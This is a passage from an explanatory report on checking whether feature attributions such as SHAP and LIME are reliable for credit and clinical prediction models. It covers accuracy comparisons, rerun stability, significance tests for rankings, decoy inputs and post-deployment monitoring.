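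Pretrained models might change this because they don't have to learn everything from one hospital's records. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 slightly outscored XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on diabetes data (0.84 against 0.83) and heart data (0.90 against 0.89). It did worse than XGBoost on two large intensive care databases (0.79 against 0.82 and 0.76 against 0.79). Both models are complex, so these results don't show how much either would gain over logistic regression.

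Accuracy is also only one consideration when choosing a model. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) rates models on six qualities, including interpretability and the amount of data they need. The rankings differ between iron deficiency screening and heart failure prediction because the two tasks have different priorities.

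### Accuracy in lending and investment

In credit, complex models now measurably outperform plain logistic regression. The table gives average AUCs from Baesens and colleagues, who also tested the models on data with fewer cases and rarer defaults.

| Data | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 default datasets | 0.715 | 0.750 | 0.764 |
| Nine datasets cut to 750 cases each | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
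| Six datasets, 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| The same six, 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

CatBoost's results fit the argument about noise. Its lead over logistic regression almost disappears with 750 cases, and CatBoost falls behind when defaults are very rare. TabPFN-3 stays ahead, probably because it also uses patterns learned from its pretraining tables. Semenova and colleagues' argument is about models that learn only from the noisy sample, so it applies less well to TabPFN-3.

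The benchmark may overstate how much accuracy a lender would lose by choosing an interpretable model. Its logistic regression did not group numerical inputs into bands or fit curves to them, and none of the 33 methods was an additive model. Baesens and colleagues cite other work in which additive models lost little accuracy. Logistic regression also predicted average risk most accurately, with an error of 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.42 for TabPFN-3. A lender could correct most of TabPFN-3's error by recalibrating the model.

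The benchmark measures accuracy, not profit, but a simple calculation can estimate what the difference in AUC is worth. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, 10% of whom would default, and approves 70,000. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and other borrowers follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUC of 0.715, about 4,250 of the approved borrowers would default. There would be about 500 fewer defaults with CatBoost's AUC of 0.750, and about 700 fewer with TabPFN-3's 0.764. If each default costs $5,000, CatBoost would save about $2.5 million and TabPFN-3 about $3.5 million. Alternatively, the lender could use CatBoost to approve about 78,000 applicants with the same default rate among approved borrowers as at an AUC of 0.715.

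The gains are larger for predicting how much of a loan the lender will lose after a default. Linear regression explained 34% of the variance, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. The signal is stronger in this task, but many of the losses are also very small or very large, which may be particularly hard for a linear model to fit.

The argument that noise favours simplicity is harder to make for share returns. In Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study, a linear regression with three inputs explained 0.16% of the variance of monthly returns, and an additive model that allowed curves but no interactions between inputs explained 0.19%. The best neural network explained about 0.4%. A strategy based on neural network forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the linear regression. At a volatility of 10% a year, the neural network strategy would return 7.4 percentage points more per year on average,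 before trading costs. The study used 60 years of data on thousands of shares, which probably helped the networks find weak interactions despite the noise.

### Objections to readable models

The coefficients of correlated inputs are unstable in simple models too, as the earlier example with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.04 showed. Making the model sparser does not help. If an analyst keeps only the input that predicts better in the sample of 5,000 cases, they will keep the weaker one about a third of the time. Their model would then explain 0.77% of the variance, compared with 0.85% if they had kept the stronger input, and few lenders would notice the difference. But an applicant could receive a different reason for refusal, because the stronger input would no longer be in the model.

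A readable model may also be only one of many that are equally good. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often, on average, two good models classify the same case differently. If good models are those with an error rate within one percentage point of the best model's, the limit is about 13% of cases when the best model's error rate is 5%, and about 40% when it is 25%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but it tended to rise with noise in most of their datasets. So although noise makes a good simple model easier to find, it can also make the choice of model, and the resulting explanations, more arbitrary.

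Rudin accepts that a small change in the data may produce a completely different model, but sees an advantage in this, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. This is useful when a doctor knows that a pattern is dangerous. However, it also allows the abuse that Kumar and colleagues warned about with neural networks, where a bank picks the model with the most convenient reasons.

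A readable model can still mislead people about causes, as the asthma pattern showed. For example, the points a scorecard assigns for high credit utilisation don't show how much a borrower's risk would fall if they paid down their cards, because people who use less of their credit may be safer borrowers for other reasons.

Breeden makes a different objection to piecewise linear models. Some lenders use small neural networks of this kind, which split borrowers into regions and apply an exact linear formula in each. Breeden calls their interpretability illusory because the formula changes at the boundaries. Suppose predicted risk rises by 0.1 percentage points for each point of utilisation up to 50%, and by 0.6 points after that. The weight on utilisation is then six times as large at 51% as at 49%.

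This problem mainly affects explanations based on slopes. Compared with using no credit, a utilisation of 49% adds 4.9 percentage points of risk and a utilisation of 51% adds 5.6, so the contribution hardly changes. The lender can also see where the boundary is and judge whether a sudden change there makes sense.

### Exact faithfulness and its limits

An interpretable model guarantees faithfulness because its points or curves are the calculation itself. They also don't vary from one viewing to the next, since no explainer is drawing random samples. This removes one source of explanation multiplicity, but retraining the model can still change the reasons for a prediction. Exact faithfulness also doesn't ensure data alignment, because a scorecard can contain a chance pattern or an input that only cancels noise.

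A lender with a readable model still has to choose which borrowers to compare a refused applicant with, and to justify that choice. The earlier 2a + b example showed that this choice can change the main reason for a refusal even when the score is very simple.

TabPFN-3, a pretrained model, predicts by combining what it learned in pretraining with the lender's table of past borrowers. Baesens and colleagues say validators should also ask whether an attribution reflects the lender's own borrowers or relationships learned in pretraining, and whether it changes when the table changes.

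Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. In Baesens and colleagues' tests with 750 cases, such a report would have shown almost no benefit from CatBoost. A lender with 100,000 applicants might find that a complex model would prevent hundreds of defaults, and could then weigh that saving against the cost of explaining and checking the model.

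## What checks can show that an explanation is fit to rely on?

A lender that keeps a complex model because it prevents more defaults still has to show that the model's explanations are good enough for the letters and reports that use them. No single test is enough, because explanations can fail in unrelated ways. The table lists nine checks in an order that could be followed by a validator, the person who tests a model before a bank or hospital relies on it.

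| Check | What it can detect | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the model with a simple one on later data | A model with too little skill to be worth explaining | Waiting for outcomes | Misleading explanations of an accurate model |
| 2. Add irrelevant inputs or shuffle the outcomes | Attributions no larger than noise receives | Retraining, sometimes many times | Proxies and suppressors |
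| 3. Rerun the explainer and retrain the model | Reasons that depend on a seed or sample | Ten or more runs of each kind | Errors that every run shares |
| 4. Compare the disagreement with random rankings | Cases that are unusually inconsistent | Little extra computation | Whether the disagreement matters |
| 5. Report intervals or ties | Rankings that are too close to call | More samples | Errors from sources the interval leaves out |
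| 6. Group correlated inputs | Credit that moves between near-duplicates | Expert judgement | Differences within a group |
| 7. Compare equally accurate models | Conclusions that depend on the choice of model | Training many models | Mistakes that all the models share |
| 8. Change inputs and run the model again | Explanations that misdescribe the model | A few model runs per case | Effects in the real world |
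| 9. Monitor the explanations in use | Changes after approval | Continuing staff time | Faults present from the start |

### Accuracy on later data

If a model predicts no better than a constant, its attributions describe noise, however consistent they are. The validator should test the model on cases from a later period than the training data, because the lender will use it on later cases. Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, tested fraud models on 590,540 card transactions. A boosted-tree model had an average precision of 0.85 when the data were split at random, but only 0.51 when the test transactions came later than the training ones. Average precision measures how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate transactions, and guessing would score about 0.03. The two tests used different transactions, so the method of splitting may not explain the whole fall.

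Uddin also combined the trees with a neural network, weighting the two by how closely their attributions agreed. The combination scored 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for the trees alone, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0027 to 0.0074, which includes zero. The combination also took about three times as long to score a transaction, so a validator would have little reason to approve it.

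An investment fund may need decades of returns to complete this check. Until then, the fund's validator should describe any attribution as an explanation of an unproven model.

### Decoy inputs and shuffled outcomes

A validator can test how much attribution noise inputs receive by adding decoys, which are shuffled copies of real inputs, and retraining the model. Shuffling a column keeps its values but breaks its link with the outcome. If a real input's attribution is no larger than the decoys', there is little evidence that the input is useful.

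An irrelevant input that resembles the decoys has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 decoys. If a model has 40 such inputs, about two will pass. With 399 decoys, the expected number falls to 0.1, but the extra columns would also make the model overfit more.

The validator can instead shuffle the outcomes and retrain the model, to see what it learns when the inputs have no real relationship to the outcomes. If an input's attribution is larger with the real outcomes than in all of 99 shuffled versions, the probability of that happening by luck is 1%. For a model that trains in ten seconds, the 99 retrainings take less than 17 minutes. With share returns, the validator should keep each month's returns together when shuffling, because shares tend to rise and fall at the same time. Shuffling each return separately would make chance patterns look weaker than they are.

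A model may really be using a decoy that receives a large attribution, so the attribution doesn't prove that the explanation method is wrong. A related test checks the method itself by replacing a model's learned weights with random ones. When Adebayo and colleagues did this to image models in 2018, some popular explanation methods still produced similar heat maps, so those maps could not have reflected what the models had learned.

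Suppressors and proxies pass both tests. In the earlier example, the best model gives the input that only cancels noise a weight of −1, so that input would easily score higher than any decoy.

Some clinical researchers already use decoys. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) describes a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care whose developers chose its inputs partly with Boruta, a program that keeps inputs that repeatedly outperform shuffled copies. But the developers used Boruta to select inputs, not to test the SHAP values they later reported.

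### Reruns and stability scores

Reruns are most informative when the validator changes one thing at a time: the explainer's seed, the training seed or the bootstrap sample of borrowers. Five runs are too few to show that an input consistently ranks first. An input that ranks first in 80% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of ranking first in all five. That chance falls to 11% with ten runs and 1% with twenty.

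The slowest computation reported by Hwang and colleagues works out at 9.6 seconds per borrower. Rerunning it ten times would take about a minute and a half for one disputed refusal and ten days for all 9,000 people in that test. A lender with a method this slow might rerun it only for a random sample of refusals and any that applicants dispute.

Uddin measured several kinds of stability separately. Across three training seeds, the ranking of inputs was most consistent for a recurrent neural network, with a Kendall's W of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the boosted trees. Adding slight noise to the inputs changed about two of the ten top-ranked inputs for the trees and almost none for the network. A validator who chose a model by stability alone would therefore have picked the network, even though it was the worst predictor in the study, with an average precision of 0.35.

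Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn such tests into a score:

reliability = 1 / (1 + D)

D is the average distance between explanations before and after a change, such as noise in the inputs, a duplicated input, retraining or the passage of time. With an ordinary distance, the score depends on the units of the attributions. A difference of five percentage points gives a score of 0.95 if the attributions are fractions (D = 0.05), but 0.17 if they are in percentage points (D = 5), so scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same scale.

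A stability score can reveal a problem with an explanation, but a high score proves little by itself, because an explanation that gives every case the same attributions scores perfectly. Sengupta and colleagues tested such an explanation, and the inputs it selected explained none of the variance in the outcome. A gradient-based explanation scored only 0.21 for stability over time, but the inputs it selected explained 87% of the variance.

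### How much disagreement is too much?

Disagreement between reruns has no natural cut-off. Hwang and colleagues compare it with the disagreement between randomly generated explanations, using one random model for rankings and another for the sizes of attributions.

The Mallows model generates rankings that vary around a fixed order. It fills each place in a ranking from the inputs not yet used, and each of these is q times as likely to be chosen as the one before it in the fixed order. At q = 0 the ranking always matches the fixed order, and as q approaches 1 every order becomes equally likely. Hwang and colleagues set q to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

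They counted a pair of runs as exceeding the baseline if the top three inputs differed by more than the average difference between random rankings at the lowest setting. Replacing just one input produces a larger difference than that average, so any change in the top three counted. By the same rule, random rankings would exceed the baseline in 57% of pairs at q = 0.3, which is more often than the real explanations reported earlier for the least stable model. The percentages reported for the explanations are useful counts of how often the top three changed, but they don't show that the explanations were less stable than random rankings.

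A second calculation in the same study avoids this problem. It averages the disagreement over all ten pairs of an applicant's five runs, then finds how often five random rankings disagree at least as much. For the German Credit applicant with the 94% predicted risk, random rankings did so only 0.2% of the time, so that applicant's explanations were exceptionally inconsistent. For the median applicant, they did so 68% of the time.

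The second random model, based on the Dirichlet distribution, divides a fixed total attribution T among d inputs. A favoured group of r inputs receives a share ρ on average, and a larger κ keeps the shares closer to their averages. The expected squared distance between two such explanations is

[2T² / (κ + 1)] × [1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r)]

For German Credit, T is 0.4, d is 16 and r is 5. The strictest setting in the study, with ρ = 0.8 and κ = 15, gives a typical distance of about 13 percentage points. If two inputs with attributions of 5.0 and 4.5 points swap attributions, the distance is 0.7 points. This baseline is a poor choice for refusal letters because the lender's main reason could change while the distance stays far below the threshold.

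Hwang and colleagues chose the settings of both models partly to match the variation they had observed. A validator can therefore use the baselines to find unusual cases, but not to decide how much instability is acceptable. That depends on how the explanation will be used, since a change in which feature ranks third may matter in a letter to an applicant but not in a chart for developers.

### Intervals and tied ranks

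*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP that give each attribution an uncertainty interval. In one example from a criminal justice dataset, the intervals for the leading inputs overlapped when the method used 100 altered copies of a person's record, but with 2,000 copies one input was clearly the most important. The method can estimate from a small first batch how many more copies it needs to reach a chosen precision. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many copies.

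The width of these intervals shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows, even if the lender trained its model on very few borrowers. In the earlier linear example, an interval for the attribution of 0.06 would be about four times as wide if it covered the sampling of the 5,000 training cases as well as the 100 reference cases. The narrow interval suits a refusal letter, which describes one particular model, but conclusions about borrowers in general require the wide one.

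*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) adds prior knowledge to LIME, for instance from other explanation methods, and reports more consistent explanations. However, a strong prior could produce the expected explanation whatever the model does.

A validator may care more about the order of the inputs than about their exact attributions. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether each place in a ranking is secure. In the simplest case, the test compares the two leading attributions and confirms first place if

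(φ₁ − φ₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂) > 1.96

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the attributions, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the individual samples used to estimate them, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples. If first place passes, the validator tests second place, and so on until a test fails. The remaining inputs should appear without ranks. The method keeps the chance of any error in the confirmed ranks to about 5%.

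Goldwasser and Hooker applied this to SHAP explanations of 30 German Credit applicants. The method confirmed a median of one place per applicant, and for more than a quarter of the applicants it could not confirm even the first. Allowing a 20% error rate raised the median to two.

A validator who keeps adding samples until the ordinary test passes will confirm too many false rankings, because each attempt is another opportunity for a false ranking to pass by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker propose either using a stricter test that remains valid whenever the validator stops, or discarding the old samples for a disputed pair before trying again. Neither method accounts for variation from retraining the model.

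### Groups of correlated inputs

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated inputs into groups, such as credit behaviour and demographics, and reporting explanations by group. This helps when the data determine a group's total contribution better than how that total is divided among its inputs, as in the earlier linear example.

Cickovic and Serafino warn that defining the groups can become a research task in its own right when many variables are correlated. The validator should settle the groups before seeing any attributions, because an analyst could otherwise hide an awkward input inside a large group. A US lender also has to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and a group label such as "credit behaviour" is probably too vague for a refusal letter. The lender would still need to choose an input from the group, and that choice may be unstable.

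One alternative to ordinary SHAP fills in missing inputs with values typical of similar cases. When Hwang and colleagues tried it on 79 patients in a diabetes dataset, two runs gave the same top three inputs 84% of the time, compared with 77% for ordinary SHAP. The two methods also used different amounts of sampling, so the improvement may not come entirely from how they treat correlated inputs.

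### Agreement among good models

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes showing users only the statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. If all these models give late payments a larger attribution than income, the explanation ranks late payments higher. If they disagree, it leaves the two unranked.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance used to define a good model. In the linear example with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.04, the lowest possible error is about 1, and models that reverse the order appear once the tolerance exceeds 0.00004. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, they appear only above 0.004. The validator should report the tolerance and try more than one. If every good model must agree, a single odd model can remove a statement that thousands of others support.

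In Wang and colleagues' simulations, such agreement was a much stronger sign that an explanation ranked the inputs correctly than that it got the direction of effects right. Its correlation with direction alignment was only 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

This check is secondary for a refusal letter, because the lender must describe the model it used. It matters more when a bank wants to tell its board or supervisor what drives default.

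### Changing the inputs directly

The most direct way to check a claim about a model is to change the input and run the model again. Cickovic and Serafino recommend these "what if" tests to move beyond attributions. A prediction usually takes a few milliseconds, so a validator can test several sizes of change for every input cited in a letter. Linked inputs, such as a card balance and utilisation, should change together.

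Uddin applied a version of this test to 1,000 frauds, using a model with 445 inputs. Uddin took the ten inputs with the largest attributions and replaced their values with those of random training transactions. For the boosted trees, this removed 56% of the difference between the fraud scores and the average score, measured in log-odds. Replacing ten randomly chosen inputs removed only about 2%. The inputs with the largest attributions clearly mattered to the model, but listing only those ten would have left out nearly half of what produced the alerts.

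A reason that fails this test may still be true. In the earlier example of the late loan and the credit cards, removing one true reason didn't reverse the refusal. Like SHAP, the test can also create impossible cases, and it doesn't show how a real borrower would behave.

People can design models or explanation methods to produce misleading attributions, so auditors need access to the model, not just its owner's charts.

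### After deployment

Once a model is in use, a lender can track how often each reason appears in its refusal letters. Suppose late payments have been the main reason in 40% of refusals, and the lender refuses 1,000 people a month. Chance alone gives the monthly figure a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A rise to 46% would be nearly four standard deviations above the usual rate, so the lender should investigate.

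When a lender's explanations shift over time, the cause could be a change in the applicants, the model or the explanation software. To check whether it is the applicants, the lender can keep a fixed set of old applications and explain them again every month with the same seeds and reference data. If those explanations change, the model or the software has changed. If they stay the same, the lender should look at who is applying.

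A change may also be correct, as in the earlier recession example. The lender still needs to keep checking predictions against outcomes, because explanations can stay the same while a model becomes less accurate.

### Ten reruns in which the top reason holds in six

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and a validator runs SHAP on the decision ten times, using the same model but 100 new reference cases each time.

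| Input | Average attribution | Runs in first place | Runs in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| High utilisation | 6.1 points | 6 | 10 |
| Late payments | 5.8 points | 4 | 10 |
| Short credit history | 1.5 points | 0 | 0 |

Six runs out of ten is weak evidence that utilisation ranks first. The 95% interval for the share of all possible runs in which it would rank first is 26% to 88%. The sizes of the attributions don't show which input ranks first either. The average gap between the top two inputs is 0.3 points, and if the gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, its 95% interval is about −0.6 to 1.2 points, which includes zero.

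The validator should therefore let the lender name high utilisation and late payments as the principal reasons, but not describe either as the main one. Both were in the top two every time, and both had much larger attributions than the short credit history. Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons but not to rank them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the key factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance, so a company that used SHAP for those would have to resolve the tie.

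More computation could do that. The number of runs needed for an expected test statistic of 1.96 is

(1.96 × 1.2 / 0.3)² ≈ 61

Sixty-one runs at 9.6 seconds each would take about ten minutes, and the test would still have only about a 50% chance of passing if the true gap is 0.3 points. Using all the training cases as the reference data might be simpler.

Suppose the validator does this and finds that utilisation contributed 0.3 points more than late payments, with almost no sampling error. The lender can then say that utilisation contributed more to this model's score, relative to those reference data. The validator next retrains the model on 20 bootstrap samples, and late payments contribute more in nine of the retrained models. The letter can stay the same, because it describes the original model. But a report to the bank's board should not claim that high utilisation is a stronger sign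 of default than late payments for applicants like this one. Data on more borrowers might settle that question, but more computation won't.

If the other four runs had instead each put a different input first, and only utilisation had appeared regularly in the top few, the lender would need to enlarge the reference sample before sending any letter. Hwang and colleagues illustrate one possible rule, which treats an input as stable if it makes the top three in at least four of five runs. They don't present this as a proven safety threshold, and an input can pass fairly easily by luck. One that makes the top three in only 60% of runs would pass 34% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten runs would reduce that to 17%.

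### Bank validation, clinical reporting and safety cases

The checks fit the three parts of validation in SR 26-2, the US guidance for banks. Comparing the model with a simple baseline belongs to the analysis of outcomes, and tracking the reasons given in letters belongs to monitoring. The other checks provide evidence of conceptual soundness. A bank should write down its limits for each check before seeing the results, and keep the random seeds and reference cases so that someone else can repeat the work.

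A bank that buys its model from a supplier needs only query access to rerun the explainer and change inputs. Tests that use decoys, shuffled outcomes or bootstrap samples require retraining the model, so the supplier would have to run them or give the bank the code and data.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging a study's risk of bias. Zhang and colleagues write that both focus on sound, complete methods and the risk of bias, not on how researchers should check explanations. A study could therefore satisfy both and still publish an unstable SHAP chart.

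Zhang and colleagues propose three additions. Researchers should check that explanations make clinical sense, both for individual patients and overall. They should repeat the SHAP analysis, for example on 1,000 bootstrap samples, and reject a model if its most influential inputs show "substantial rank instability" or change direction. They should also check that each influential input has a plausible biological or clinical reason to matter. The second addition leaves researchers to decide how much instability is substantial. The third would have flagged the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, but it could also reject a good model that uses a patient's sex only to correct a blood test.

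A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Jia, McDermid and colleagues examined the role of explanations in such arguments in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022). Their example was a model that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They concluded that explanation methods can provide valuable evidence but cannot establish safety on their own.

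The checks could support specific steps in a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that clinicians will notice when a prediction depends on a wrong entry in a patient's record. The developer can change the inputs to test whether the explanation chart describes the model, and rerun the explanation to test whether the chart stays the same when a nurse reopens the record. The developer would still need a trial to show that clinicians notice the error. There is reason to doubt that they would, because heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

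There is little public evidence that banks or hospitals run these checks routinely. The Bank of England's 2024 figure for firms that monitor robustness and stability does not show whether they tested their explanations. CFPB examiners told some lenders to validate their methods for choosing reasons, which suggests that those lenders had not done enough. Most published results come from researchers working with public datasets, as Uddin did.
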